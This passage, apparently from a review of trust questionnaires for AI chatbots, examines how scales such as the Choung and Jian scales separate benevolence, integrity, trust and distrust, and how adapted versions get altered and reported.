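Only 18% of the participants owned the assistant they rated. People who hardly know a product judge it mostly by its maker's reputation, so these figures probably overstate the company's influence on someone who talks to a chatbot every day. Weidmüller's finding about experience is another reason not to assume that the results for 2018 assistants still hold.

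Interviews can show more directly whom people have in mind. In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), users of a bird identification app judged its benevolence by the reputation of the birding community, to which they and the developers belonged. One user contrasted the app with advertisements, which the user said had "malicious intent". Another contrasted it with voice assistants that might be monitoring people. These users were clearly judging the people and purposes behind the software. But a chatbot has many more opportunities than a bird identification app to seem kind or unkind itself.

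*The persuasive power of large language models* provides experimental evidence, because the researchers varied the maker and kept the rest of the description the same. In April 2026, 403 American adults read a paragraph about a new language model. Some read that it was called DiscoveryAI and came from an American company, while the others read that it was called ZhengheAI and came from a Chinese company. All of them filled in the Choung scale before talking to the model.

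The Chinese label lowered human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.26, *p* = .009). With a difference this small, a randomly chosen person rating the American model would report more human-like trust than a randomly chosen person rating the Chinese one about 57% of the time. Functionality trust didn't differ significantly (*p* = .976), and the data favoured "no difference" by about 20 to 1.

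General liking can't easily explain this result, because people who disliked the Chinese model should have marked down its competence too. The company reading predicts this pattern. A version of the software reading could also explain it, since participants may have suspected that a Chinese company would build a bias into the model. In that case, they distrusted the software because of who made it, and there may be no clear answer to whether they meant the company or the chatbot.

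The difference may also fade with use. After a three-round debate with the model (GPT-4o in both groups), participants rated its objectivity, and the label made no significant difference to their ratings. Participants didn't complete the trust scale again, so it is unknown whether human-like trust in the model labeled Chinese had recovered by then.

### Benevolence and integrity in the Choung scale

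The same answers show how hard it can be to separate one motive from another. The researchers' preferred two-factor model, which merges benevolence with integrity, fit poorly by one measure (RMSEA = .106). They traced much of the misfit to two benevolence items, one about whether the AI cares about people's well-being and the other about whether it is sincerely concerned with users' problems. Answers to these two items were more alike than their shared factor could explain.

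The researchers therefore let the two items' errors correlate, which allows the items to share something besides human-like trust. The RMSEA fell to .076 and the CFI rose to .978. The researchers called the fit excellent, although the RMSEA was still above Hu and Bentler's cutoff of .06.

Their explanation is that the two items overlap in meaning and wording, which is true. But both items also attribute concern to software. If some participants thought a language model could be honest but couldn't care about anybody, they would have rated both items lower while answering the integrity items normally, which would have produced the same extra correlation. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

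Cronbach's alpha was .94 for human-like trust and .95 for functionality trust, but a high alpha doesn't establish whether benevolence and integrity are one construct or two, or whether people were rating the software or its maker.

Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so the researchers merged them. These answers therefore can't support a claim that people found the model honest but uncaring, or the reverse. The correlation is weaker evidence that chatbot users can't tell honesty from kindness, because these participants knew the model only from one paragraph. It mentioned education, customer service and creative writing but gave no indication of whether the model was truthful or considerate. People might also give a stranger similar ratings for benevolence and integrity after such a brief description, but the study didn't test this, since no group rated a person.

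Other results are mixed on whether users separate benevolence from integrity. Lankton and McKnight's students, who knew Facebook well, did separate them, and the two also formed separate factors in the German surveys about voice assistants. They merged in Choung and colleagues' original analysis and in the Human-AI Trust Scale. Familiarity may partly explain the difference, but the studies also used different items, so it's hard to be sure.

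The question matters because a chatbot can be kind without being truthful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, measures "moral trust" by combining six items, including whether the model is truthful, is considerate and has goodwill. A flattering chatbot might seem very considerate but not very truthful, and the combined score would hide this. If users can't tell consideration from truthfulness, combining the items loses no information, but those users will also be easy to flatter.

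### When people can say that an item does not apply

Most trust questionnaires make people choose a number even when they think the question is senseless. In 2021, researchers in human-robot interaction let participants mark any item as inapplicable, either to the robot they saw or to robots in general. Their first study showed participants a robot that didn't look human, in a scenario about evacuating a building during a fire. Participants marked several items as inapplicable, including "This robot is principled".

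A second study used a humanoid robot and a game scenario. The rate of "inapplicable" answers changed, even for items that people had called inapplicable to all robots. Whether a motive item makes sense to people therefore seems to depend partly on the situation, not only on a settled view about robots.

Overall trust scores stayed much the same despite the inapplicable answers, which is reassuring for anyone who needs only a total. But the researchers warned that people often misinterpret such scores. This might happen when a questionnaire has no "not applicable" option. Suppose 70% of users give "The chatbot is honest" an average of 5 out of 7, and the other 30% think software can be neither honest nor dishonest. The overall average would be 3.8 if the second group answered 1, but 4.7 if they chose the midpoint, 4, even though everyone's opinion of the chatbot is the same in both cases.

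In the German surveys, the assistants averaged about 4.6 out of 7 for competence but only 3.4 for benevolence. Participants may have thought that Alexa was a little selfish or that it had no intentions, and either belief could produce the same low score.

The rates for robots probably don't carry over to chatbots, which have no bodies and work mostly through conversation, but the effect of the situation probably does. Calling a chatbot "principled" is odd when it fixes spreadsheets, but makes more sense when someone asks it whether to report a colleague for fraud. A scale could therefore pass a test with one group of chatbot users and fail it with another.

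*Mortal vs. Machine*, which presents a scale for comparing robots with human co-workers, avoids the problem by leaving out benevolence. One reason it gives is that robots can't have genuine goodwill. That is a poor reason to drop a question about what users believe, since users may wrongly believe that robots have it. Its other reason, that many people drop out when they meet benevolence items, is more persuasive. The scale keeps ability and adds "value congruence", which is whether the robot weighs competing priorities as the user would. People can judge this without deciding whether the robot wishes them well.

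Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert place the burden of proof on the opposite side, seeing no compelling reason to prefer one measure of trustworthiness for a particular kind of agent until there is evidence for it. This is a fair criticism of researchers who reject interpersonal items on principle. But it's also a reason to collect the evidence, and researchers can't collect much of it with a questionnaire that has no "does not apply" option.

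### How the wording changes the question

Some recent studies reword motive items to try to make them less odd. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adapts the 2002 website scale by McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar to an AI system that checks facts. One benevolence item is now that the system "was developed with good intentions", which attributes the motive to the developers instead of the software. The honesty item still describes the system itself as honest, which is sensible because a fact-checker can mislead people even if its developers meant well. But the benevolence and honesty items are now about different parties, so a gap between their ratings could reflect that difference.

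*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* keeps the assistant as the subject but mixes motives with behaviour. Its integrity items include "This AI assistant is honest" and one about whether the assistant provides unbiased information. Users can judge bias from the answers they get, whereas honesty usually implies that someone knows the truth and chooses to tell it. If people said only the honesty item didn't apply, researchers could still learn something about integrity from the bias item.

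*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measures perceived trustworthiness with two items, one about honesty and one about whether the advisor was loyal and had the user's best interest at heart. The word "advisor" suits both people and machines, which is a good start for comparing them. But the second item combines loyalty with motives, so someone who thinks an AI has no motives can only pick the middle or disagree, and disagreeing would look like accusing the AI of disloyalty or bad motives.

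### An experiment with a person, a company and a chatbot

A better test would give people the same advice and the same items, and vary only whom or what they are rating. Participants could read a conversation about choosing a phone contract. One group would learn that the adviser was a person, another that it was a company's advice service, and a third that it was a chatbot. Each group would rate the adviser's ability, integrity and benevolence, with "does not apply" and "don't know" as separate options.

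The company group matters because companies don't have feelings either, yet customers readily say whether a firm cares about them. If people called benevolence inapplicable to the chatbot but not to the company, they would be objecting to machines in particular. If they called it inapplicable to both, they would be taking the item literally, as a question about a mind.

Researchers would then test measurement invariance among the people who answered. They would need several hundred people in each group and would have to report the rate of "does not apply" alongside the test. Otherwise the items could pass only because everyone who found them absurd had dropped out of the analysis. The test would also show whether a correlation near .966 between benevolence and integrity is specific to AI.

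To separate the three readings, the researchers could vary what participants in the chatbot group are told and shown. Some would learn that the company earns a commission on expensive contracts, some would see the chatbot volunteer a cheaper option, and some would see the original conversation in a more attractive layout. If the commission lowered benevolence ratings and the cheaper option hardly mattered, people would mostly be rating the company, and the items should name it. If the cheaper option mattered more, the items should ask about the chatbot. If the layout raised every rating, including ability, the scale would measure how much people liked the product.

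The researchers should repeat the ratings after a few weeks of real use, because first impressions of an unfamiliar chatbot may depend heavily on its maker. They should also include a more personal task than choosing a phone contract, such as talking through a bereavement. People may accept questions about kindness in that setting that they would reject when choosing a contract.

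## Whether the Jian scale keeps its structure when applied to AI

Researchers usually combine the Jian scale's seven favourable items and five reversed unfavourable ones into a single score, on the assumption that trust and distrust are opposites. But in tests of the finished scale, answers to the favourable and unfavourable items have repeatedly formed two separate groups. People may be able to trust and distrust a chatbot at the same time, or they may just answer negative statements differently from positive ones.

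### A test with chatbots and automated cars

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They showed 1,485 US adults two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with one system working well and the other failing. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one made mistakes like the claim about 50 and 5000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants answered all 12 items, with "system" replaced by "AI", which produced 2,970 sets of answers.

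| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .157 | .085 | .887 |
| Separate trust and distrust factors | .103 | .051 | .952 |
| Hu and Bentler's cutoff | below .06 | .08 or lower | .95 or higher |

The one-factor model missed all three cutoffs. The two-factor model fitted much better, but its RMSEA was still far too high, so some items must be alike for a reason besides trust and distrust. Near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable" are a likely cause. Scharowski and colleagues were harsher in an earlier version of the paper, calling the scale's quality "somewhat acceptable" only with two factors and after removing items. In the final version, they keep all 12 items but strongly advise against adding them into one score.

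The trust items (alpha = .94) and distrust items (alpha = .88) were reliable and clearly distinguished good AI from bad.

| What people watched | Average trust (1–7) | Average distrust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Whether the AI was good or bad accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. The videos had much less effect on how cheerful or enthusiastic people felt, so the scale was not just measuring a good mood.

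But this was an easy test, because participants already knew that 50 is smaller than 5000. They also rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at only 8 out of 100, so they hardly needed to trust the chatbot. The test doesn't show how the scale would perform when a chatbot gives a plausible but wrong answer about someone's medicines.

Trust and distrust correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the correlations of about −.95 reported by Jian and colleagues. But the earlier correlations came from ratings of words, which are weak evidence of whether one person can feel some trust and some distrust toward the same machine.

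Even the correlation of −.70 is partly a result of the study's design. Half the ratings were of AI that worked and half were of AI that failed, and this difference alone pushes trust and distrust scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who had watched the same video, so the two scores are less strongly opposed than −.70 suggests.

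Scharowski and colleagues checked the items separately for each of the four videos, found no substantial differences, and pooled all the answers for the factor analysis. That check is useful, but it doesn't establish that the loadings and intercepts are equal for chatbots and cars, and they did not report a test of measurement invariance between the two. Because a car can physically injure people, they might give it a higher rating than an equally distrusted chatbot on the item about a "harmful or injurious outcome". The good chatbot scored higher than the good car, 4.57 to 4.10, but this may not mean that people trusted it more.

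### A more favourable verdict

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues concluded that the same scale is a valid measure of trust in AI. They used written scenarios instead of videos. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan. The assistant had previously led them either to a plan they liked or to one with poor reception and too little data. The second study, also with 270 participants, varied the system's integrity. In the low-integrity version, the assistant had listed plans from companies that had paid first, without saying so.

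The researchers averaged all 12 items into one score, and the better system scored higher in every comparison. The phone-plan assistant averaged 5.03 when it performed well and 3.38 when it performed badly. In the integrity study, it averaged 5.09 when it was fair and 2.83 when it hid the sponsorship. A scale written for automation can therefore register dishonesty as well as incompetence.

Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the systems. Models that included trust explained between 70% and 88% of the variation in those intentions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one intention item, "I would follow the system's recommendation", is close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by trust.

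A result about people's general tendency to trust bears more directly on whether trust in people resembles trust in machines. People who said they readily trusted machines also tended to trust the AI, at least when it had behaved well, but those who readily trusted other people mostly trusted it no more than anyone else.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. In the first study, every item loaded clearly on one factor except "I am wary of the system", which loaded on both (.40 and .48). In the second study, they compared two versions of the two-factor model that differed only in which factor included this item. The version that grouped it with the other distrust items fitted better (CFI = .96, RMSEA = .09). They called the fit of both versions adequate to good, although they cited an RMSEA cutoff of .06 for good fit.

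| | Scharowski and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample for the confirmatory analysis | 1,485 people, 2,970 sets of answers | 270 people |
| What people rated | A chatbot and a car on video | A car, a phone-plan assistant or a flight-booking app in a written scenario |
| Models compared | One factor against two | Two versions of the two-factor model |
| Best fit | CFI .952, RMSEA .103 | CFI .96, RMSEA .09 |
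| Main grounds for the verdict | One factor fits badly | The total responds to the system's behaviour and predicts intentions |
| Score used or recommended | Trust and distrust separately | One average |

The best statistical models fit about equally well, so the teams disagree mainly because they asked different questions. Scharowski and colleagues asked whether answers to the scale's 12 items reflect one attitude, while McGrath and colleagues asked whether the average of those answers is useful. An average of two related attitudes can help distinguish good AI from bad, especially when both attitudes vary with the AI's quality.

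McGrath and colleagues argue that the scale's items measure something similar because the whole scale is highly reliable, with an alpha of .94 in both studies. But a scale that mixes two attitudes can also have a high alpha. McGrath and colleagues also raise the possibility that trust and distrust both reflect a broader trust factor. Comparing model fit can't test this, because with only two factors, a model that puts a broader factor above them fits exactly as well as one in which they merely correlate.

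### The three-item version

Twelve items are too many for a researcher who wants to measure trust every few minutes during a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short form, the S-TIAS, with three items:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

The three items in the short form were chosen partly because answers to them correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions to use the AI. All three are favourable, so the short form doesn't measure distrust and avoids the problem of how to score it.

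The researchers then tested the full scale and the short form on different participants in two new studies of the phone-plan assistant, with 182 and 180 people.

| What the assistant had done | Average on 12 items | Average on 3 items |
|---|---|---|
| Performed badly | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Performed well | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Hidden the sponsorship | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Ranked the plans fairly | 4.79 | 5.30 |

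The short form separated good assistants from bad at least as well as the full scale did. It also detected the hidden sponsorship, although none of its items mentions honesty. But scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. The assistant that performed badly scored 0.79 points lower on the short form than on the full scale, so someone comparing its short-form score with another assistant's full-scale score could mistake a difference between questionnaires for a difference in trust.

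The short form had an alpha of .97, which with three items implies an average correlation of about .92, so the items are nearly redundant. The short form is fine for tracking whether trust goes up or down, but it reveals little about why.

When Kopka and colleagues shortened their scale of trust in AI health advice, they kept two trust items and two distrust items so that researchers could still examine trust and distrust separately.

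### Two factors with other machines

The same division appears with simpler technology. Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, had 60 students monitor a system with an automated aid and answer the Jian items after each of three rounds. A model with two related factors fitted better than a model with one factor or two unrelated ones, though 60 people is a small sample for such an analysis. In 2023, Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann found two factors for an AI that estimated property values, but had to remove some items to get an acceptable fit. That AI always behaved well, which is why Scharowski and colleagues later added systems that failed.

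*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) combined data from six experiments by the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulation, and 91 of them supplied 503 usable sets of answers. The two factors, trust and distrust, appeared both in the full data and when the researchers kept only one set per person. The item "I am familiar with the system" fitted worst, as it had in 2008. This is unsurprising, since someone can trust a chatbot less because they know it well.

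Wright and colleagues had also removed sets of answers they considered contradictory, which were those where at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers before reversal. This rule removes careless people who circle 6 for every item, but it also removes people who trust and distrust the agent about equally. Those people would be the most useful to study if the two attitudes can coexist.

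Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian scale with a version of Madsen and Gregor's scale that covers performance, process and purpose. Their data came from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments with an imperfect alarm. The students answered more than once, so the analysis separated differences between people from changes in one person's answers.

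The two scales were only weakly related. Jian trust scores predicted all three parts of the other scale, but distrust scores predicted none. Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the full Jian scale to measure trust in studies based on Lee and See's theory, because its distrust items don't necessarily measure what the theory describes.

Together, these studies make a one-factor model hard to defend for chatbots, cars or alarms. They can't show what causes the second factor, though, because they all used nearly the same unfavourable items. If negative wording creates that factor, it will appear whenever researchers reuse those items.

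### Distrust or negative wording

Scharowski and colleagues favour the view that distrust is a separate attitude from trust. A user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it when it cites scientific papers could reasonably score high on both. Someone who has never used a chatbot might score low on both. A single trust score can't distinguish that newcomer, who doesn't know enough, from a user who has learned to be suspicious.

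Their evidence includes correlations between the scores and people's feelings after the videos. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If distrust were only trust reversed, each kind of feeling should correlate about equally strongly with trust and distrust, but with opposite signs.

However, some people choose higher numbers than others whatever the question. This raises every correlation, making positive ones stronger and negative ones weaker. These figures show that pattern, so the way people use the answer scale may have affected them.

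People may also overlook or misread negative items, and careless answers can then produce a factor made up only of those items. Researchers have found such distortions in questionnaires about usability and website appearance. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result, but reply that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, while there were none for a similar split in usability or website design. That is a good reason to measure distrust, but it isn't evidence that these five items measure it.

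A third possibility is that the factors differ in subject. Deception and underhandedness concern a machine's character, while most of the favourable items concern whether it works or whether the user feels confident in it. "The system has integrity" helps test this because it is about character but worded favourably. In Wright and colleagues' data, with one set of answers per person, this item correlated at .81 with "dependable" but only .46 with the reversed item about underhandedness. Answers followed the item's favourable wording more than its subject, so a division between character and performance probably isn't the main explanation. The result is consistent with both of the other explanations.

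The videos also do little to show whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If they are separate, something should be able to change one much more than the other, but these videos changed both about equally. Replacing the bad chatbot with the good one raised average trust by 2.57 points and lowered average distrust by 2.50. For the cars, the changes were 2.04 and 2.05.

The published scale also puts all five unfavourable items before the seven favourable ones, so an effect of item order would divide the answers in the same place as an effect of wording. In 2019, Gutzwiller and colleagues asked whether the scale has a positive bias. A bias that raised everyone's trust score equally wouldn't create a second factor or change the gap between a good chatbot and a bad one, but it would matter if a company wanted to call an average of 5 out of 7 high.

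### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could separate wording from distrust by writing trust and distrust items in both positive and negative forms and presenting them in random order. For example, they could measure trust with "I would rely on this chatbot's answer" and "I would not rely on this chatbot's answer", and distrust with "I need to be on my guard with this chatbot" and "I can let my guard down with this chatbot". If the two items about guarding grouped together, distrust would look like a separate attitude. If "I would not rely" grouped with "I need to be on my guard" instead, the second factor would mostly reflect wording. The answers may show both patterns, so the analysis should include factors for distrust and for wording and estimate the size of each.

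Experiments could add evidence that doesn't depend on which items group together. Participants might use two chatbots that write equally well, one with no known faults and one that sometimes invents references. If distrust is separate from trust, the invented references should raise distrust much more than they lower trust. Researchers could also count how often participants check the references. If distrust scores predicted checking among people with the same trust score, they would be useful even if item wording explained part of the second factor.

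### One score or two

Until someone runs such tests, a study's conclusion can depend on which score it uses. For example, a company might update its chatbot and ask users to answer the Jian items before and after the update. If *T* is the average of the seven trust items and *D* is the average of the five distrust items before reverse-scoring, the combined score is [7*T* + 5(8 − *D*)] / 12.

| | Trust | Distrust | Combined score |
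|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.25 |
| After the update | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.25 |

A researcher who looked only at the combined score would conclude that the update made no difference. The separate scores suggest that users now both trust and distrust the chatbot much more, perhaps because it can do many new things but has started to invent sources.

The combined score also has an advantage that the advice to abandon it leaves out. Suppose users' opinions hadn't changed, but something about the second survey led them to answer two points higher on every item. The trust and distrust scores would both rise by two points, and a researcher might mistake this for a real change in attitudes. The combined score would rise by only a third of a point, because reversing the distrust items cancels most of the shift.

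In one of Wright and colleagues' experiments, 20 people worked with the agent under four conditions. The combined score was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves than when the agent inferred it from their input (*p* < .01). When trust and distrust were scored separately, the fall in trust was only marginally significant (*p* < .06), and distrust didn't differ significantly. Still, average trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and average distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55, both consistent with the lower combined score. With so few participants, the two scoring methods differ mainly in how certain the result is.

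Researchers who use all 12 items should therefore report the trust and distrust averages separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend. Readers can calculate the combined score from the two averages but can't recover the averages from the combined score. Scharowski and colleagues also ask researchers to check the factors in their own data or, if the sample is too small, to share the data so that others can combine it with data from other studies.

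## How adapted scales are altered and reported

When Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale on AI, they kept all 12 items and changed one word. Researchers who study chatbots often change far more. They may take two items from one scale and three from another, rewrite them, translate them and change the answer options, then cite the original scales. Evidence that the originals work may not apply to the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers changes to the Jian scale, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering its components.

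### Renaming the target

The smallest change to a scale item is replacing a noun. Nordheim and colleagues turned "I trust this website" into "I trust this chatbot", which probably changed the item's meaning very little. They changed more when they turned "Top management is very capable of performing its job" into "The chatbot is well equipped for the task it is set to do." The original item is about managers' ability, but the new one could just as easily be about what the developers gave the chatbot to work with.

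Changing the noun in a scale item also doesn't guarantee that people will have the new target in mind. When Nordheim and colleagues asked customers what made them trust the chatbot, 25 of the 146 who gave a meaningful answer (17%) mentioned the company behind it, including one who trusted the people who had programmed it. Another customer wouldn't use the word "trust" for anything that isn't alive.

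Journalists, policymakers and researchers call decision-making systems "algorithms", "artificial intelligence" or "computer programs", and all three names can be accurate. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues found that the choice of term affected what people thought such systems were like and how they evaluated them, including how much they trusted them. Two teams could therefore test the same system under different names and get different results.

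The word "AI" might change people's trust, for example by making them expect more of the system, or it might change only how they understand an item. "The program is reliable" may make people think of crashes, and "The AI is reliable" may make them think of wrong answers. In the measurement model, the first would change the person's trust (*η*), while the second would change the item's intercept (*ν*) or loading (*λ*). Researchers can't tell which has happened from a difference in average ratings. Langer and colleagues studied decision-making systems, so the effect may be smaller for a chatbot that people already know by name.

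Replacing "system" with "AI" in the Jian items may itself affect the scores. This matters little within a study that uses the same label throughout, but more when researchers compare its results with those of a study that used "system" or "assistant".

### Changing the items and the answers

Researchers often shorten scales to save time. Among the privacy studies that Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed, one used three items from a 13-item scale, and another used only one of an established scale's four parts. Shortening a scale usually lowers its alpha. For example, if the average correlation between items stays at .3, cutting a scale from twelve items to three lowers alpha from .84 to .56. Researchers can avoid this drop by keeping the items that correlate most strongly with each other, but the remaining items may then cover only whether users find a chatbot reliable, and not whether they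 find it honest.

Items can also go missing by accident. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reproduces a questionnaire about trust in a teammate, with a note that questions 9 and 10 seem to be missing. Anyone who copies this version will use a shorter scale than the original.

Merging scales can combine items that rest on different definitions of trust, such as a belief about competence and a willingness to be vulnerable. A researcher who has chosen a definition can decide which items fit it. But Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) found in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* that researchers don't commonly build a definition into their experiments. They warn that this can exaggerate findings or make results hard to compare. Their supplement lists 11 definitions from 24 papers, about 30% of those surveyed. If the list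 is complete, the other 70% gave no definition, so their readers have no standard for judging whether a missing item matters.

New answer options can change scores even when the items stay the same. The Jian scale's options run from "not at all" to "extremely", so 4 out of 7 means a moderate amount. Many adaptations run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. A user who is slightly confident in a chatbot might choose 3 on the original options but 5 on the new ones, because she somewhat agrees that she is confident.

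The number of response options also varies, from five to 11 in the questionnaires in the supplement by Vereschak and colleagues. Researchers can convert a 4 out of 5 into a 5.5 out of 7, but this doesn't correct for differences in how the options are labelled.

Nordheim and colleagues made a bigger change to a measure of human-likeness. In the original, people rated a character on a scale from "artificial" to "lifelike". For chatbots, the researchers replaced that pair with two statements to agree or disagree with, "The chatbot is realistic" and "The chatbot is authentic". A customer might call a chatbot authentic because it openly admits to being a machine, which is nearly the opposite of "lifelike" in the original.

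Translation can cause similar problems, since a word may have no exact equivalent. If the closest word is harsher, people will agree with the item less often, and the item will have a lower intercept in that language. Researchers commonly ask a second translator to translate the items back into the original language, then compare the result with the original. This catches wrong words, but it doesn't replace a test of measurement invariance.

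Wording can also change within one language. The supplement's copy of the Jian scale adds "(concealed)" after "underhanded", a gloss that is not in Jian and colleagues' 1998 report. This may help people who don't know the word "underhanded", but it also changes the item. A user who doesn't think a language model is sly might still agree that it behaves in a concealed manner, because nobody can see how it works.

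*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) lists "confidence" as one of the five parts of Madsen and Gregor's scale, but Madsen and Gregor called that part "faith". Their faith items are about believing a system's advice without knowing that it is correct. A user can instead be confident in a system because they have checked its advice many times.

Item order may also affect the answers. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller and colleagues found that ratings on the original Jian scale are skewed towards the positive end. If the fixed order contributes to the skew, presenting the items in random order could reduce it, but the scores would then be harder to compare with older ones. Gutzwiller and colleagues counted at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, though the true number may be lower because researchers don't always mention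 their changes.

### From the Jian scale to a finance chatbot

A study of finance chatbots shows how such changes accumulate. In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns*, Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) measured trust with five items from Cecilie Nordheim's 2018 master's thesis. They noted that Nordheim had adapted the items from the Jian scale and from Corritore and colleagues' scale for websites. The 2019 article by Nordheim and colleagues, which appears to report the same study as the thesis, describes what happened to each item.

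| Source | Original item | Chatbot item |
|---|---|---|
| Corritore and colleagues | "I believe this website is trustworthy" | "I experience this chatbot as trustworthy" |
| Corritore and colleagues | "I believe this website will not act in a way that harms me" | I do not think it "will act in a way that is disadvantageous for me" |
| Corritore and colleagues | "I trust this website" | "I trust this chatbot" |
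| Jian scale | "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" | "I'm suspicious of this chatbot" |
| Jian scale | "The system is deceptive" | "The chatbot appears deceptive" |

The evidence for the two source scales differed greatly. Jian and colleagues had reported no test of their finished scale, and experts for the HRI Scale Database called the way they chose the number of factors non-standard. Corritore, Marble and colleagues tested their scale on two websites in *Measuring Online Trust of Websites* (2005). They split their sample for a confirmatory factor analysis and reported high reliability and good convergent and discriminant validity. But this evidence is for the complete questionnaire about websites and doesn't automatically apply to three of its items in a questionnaire about chatbots.

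Some of the rewording is an improvement. The new item about suspicion no longer covers three things at once, although none of the five items now mentions intent. Replacing "harms" with "disadvantageous" sets a stricter standard for the chatbot. A chatbot that steers a customer towards an expensive phone contract is acting to her disadvantage, even if she wouldn't say it had harmed her.

The customers answered in Norwegian, and the English wording in the article is the first author's translation. "I experience this chatbot as trustworthy" may therefore differ from the website item partly because it was translated back into English. The article doesn't print the Norwegian items, so readers can't check this. Nordheim and colleagues also changed the answer options for the Jian items, which now run from "disagree completely" to "agree completely".

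The results raise doubts about whether the five items belong together. Nordheim and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the items for all their measures. On the component for trust, the reversed item about deception loaded at .70 and the one about suspicion at .45, but the three website items loaded at only .26 to .34. The weakest was "I trust this chatbot", which loaded more strongly on the component for expertise (.37). The component for trust therefore seems to reflect a lack of suspicion more than it reflects trust.

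This resembles the split between favourable and unfavourable items in the full Jian scale, but merging the scales has made it harder to explain because all three website items are favourable and both Jian items are unfavourable. The difference between the two sets could come from their different sources, from the negative wording of the Jian items, or from distrust being a separate attitude from trust.

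Nordheim and colleagues openly reported the weak loadings, which they considered unsurprising for a concept as broad as trust. They kept all five items and recommended further validation. For reliability, they said only that alpha was above .70. They had also excluded five people who seemed not to have noticed that some items were reversed. Excluding them was reasonable, but such people's answers tend to lower alpha, so the exclusion may have made the scale look slightly more consistent than it would be in ordinary use.

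Ng and colleagues then used almost the same five items, in English, with 410 people in the UK. Participants read about a chatbot from a bank they regularly used, either XRO23, which was purely technical, or Emma, which was polite and encouraging. Both chatbots were described as secure, accurate and predictable. Participants didn't talk to either chatbot, whereas Nordheim's customers had just finished a real conversation.

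When Ng and colleagues introduced the trust scale, they reported an alpha of .76 from Nordheim's thesis, so that figure presumably describes the Norwegian customers' answers. The results table gives an alpha of .887 for the finance study itself. Neither figure is evidence about the complete Jian scale or the complete website scale.

With five items, an alpha of .76 implies an average correlation between items of about .39, and an alpha of .887 implies about .61. The British participants' answers were therefore much more consistent from item to item. They may have formed one general impression because they had only a short, favourable description to go on. The change of language or population could also explain the difference. The higher alpha isn't evidence that the scale had become a better measure of trust.

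In the finance paper, Ng and colleagues name both original scales but don't mention that Nordheim kept only two of the 12 Jian items, that her customers answered in Norwegian, or that some items loaded weakly. They describe their questionnaires as validated and report no factor analysis of their own. However, they printed all five items and calculated a new alpha, so readers can at least trace what they did. They also kept the label in the items constant by using "this chatbot" for both Emma and XRO23.

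Participants saw Emma as more human than XRO23, but their trust in the two didn't differ significantly. Ng and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with a chatbot before its manner affects their trust. Alternatively, the five items may not measure the kind of trust that a warm manner increases. Two of them are about suspicion and deception, and neither description gave people a reason to suspect anything.

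### What papers report about their scales

The finance study printed its items, as did more than 80% of the papers in the review by Leschanowsky and colleagues. But the reviewers found that papers often cited a source scale without describing their changes to it. Readers then have to find the original and compare the two versions, which they can't do if the paper doesn't print its items.

To find out how thoroughly researchers had checked their scales, Leschanowsky and colleagues used a scoring system by Rohan and colleagues. They scored only papers whose scales had more than one item, and each paper could earn one point in each of three categories:

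- For internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha earned half a point and composite reliability, a similar measure calculated from the loadings, earned the other half.
- For convergent validity, the point depended on two measures, the factor loadings and the average variance extracted.
- For discriminant validity, a paper earned the full point if the researchers had assessed it at all.

The values also had to meet customary thresholds, such as an alpha above .70. The percentages below are averages across papers.

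| Scales | Internal consistency | Convergent validity | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Privacy and security | 76% | 63% | 63% |

The 45% measures how often papers reported reliability, not how many of the trust scales were reliable. A quarter of the trust papers reported only alpha, and these count half, adding 12.5 percentage points. If no paper reported composite reliability alone, the other 32.5 points come from the roughly one third of papers that reported both measures, and just over 40% reported neither.

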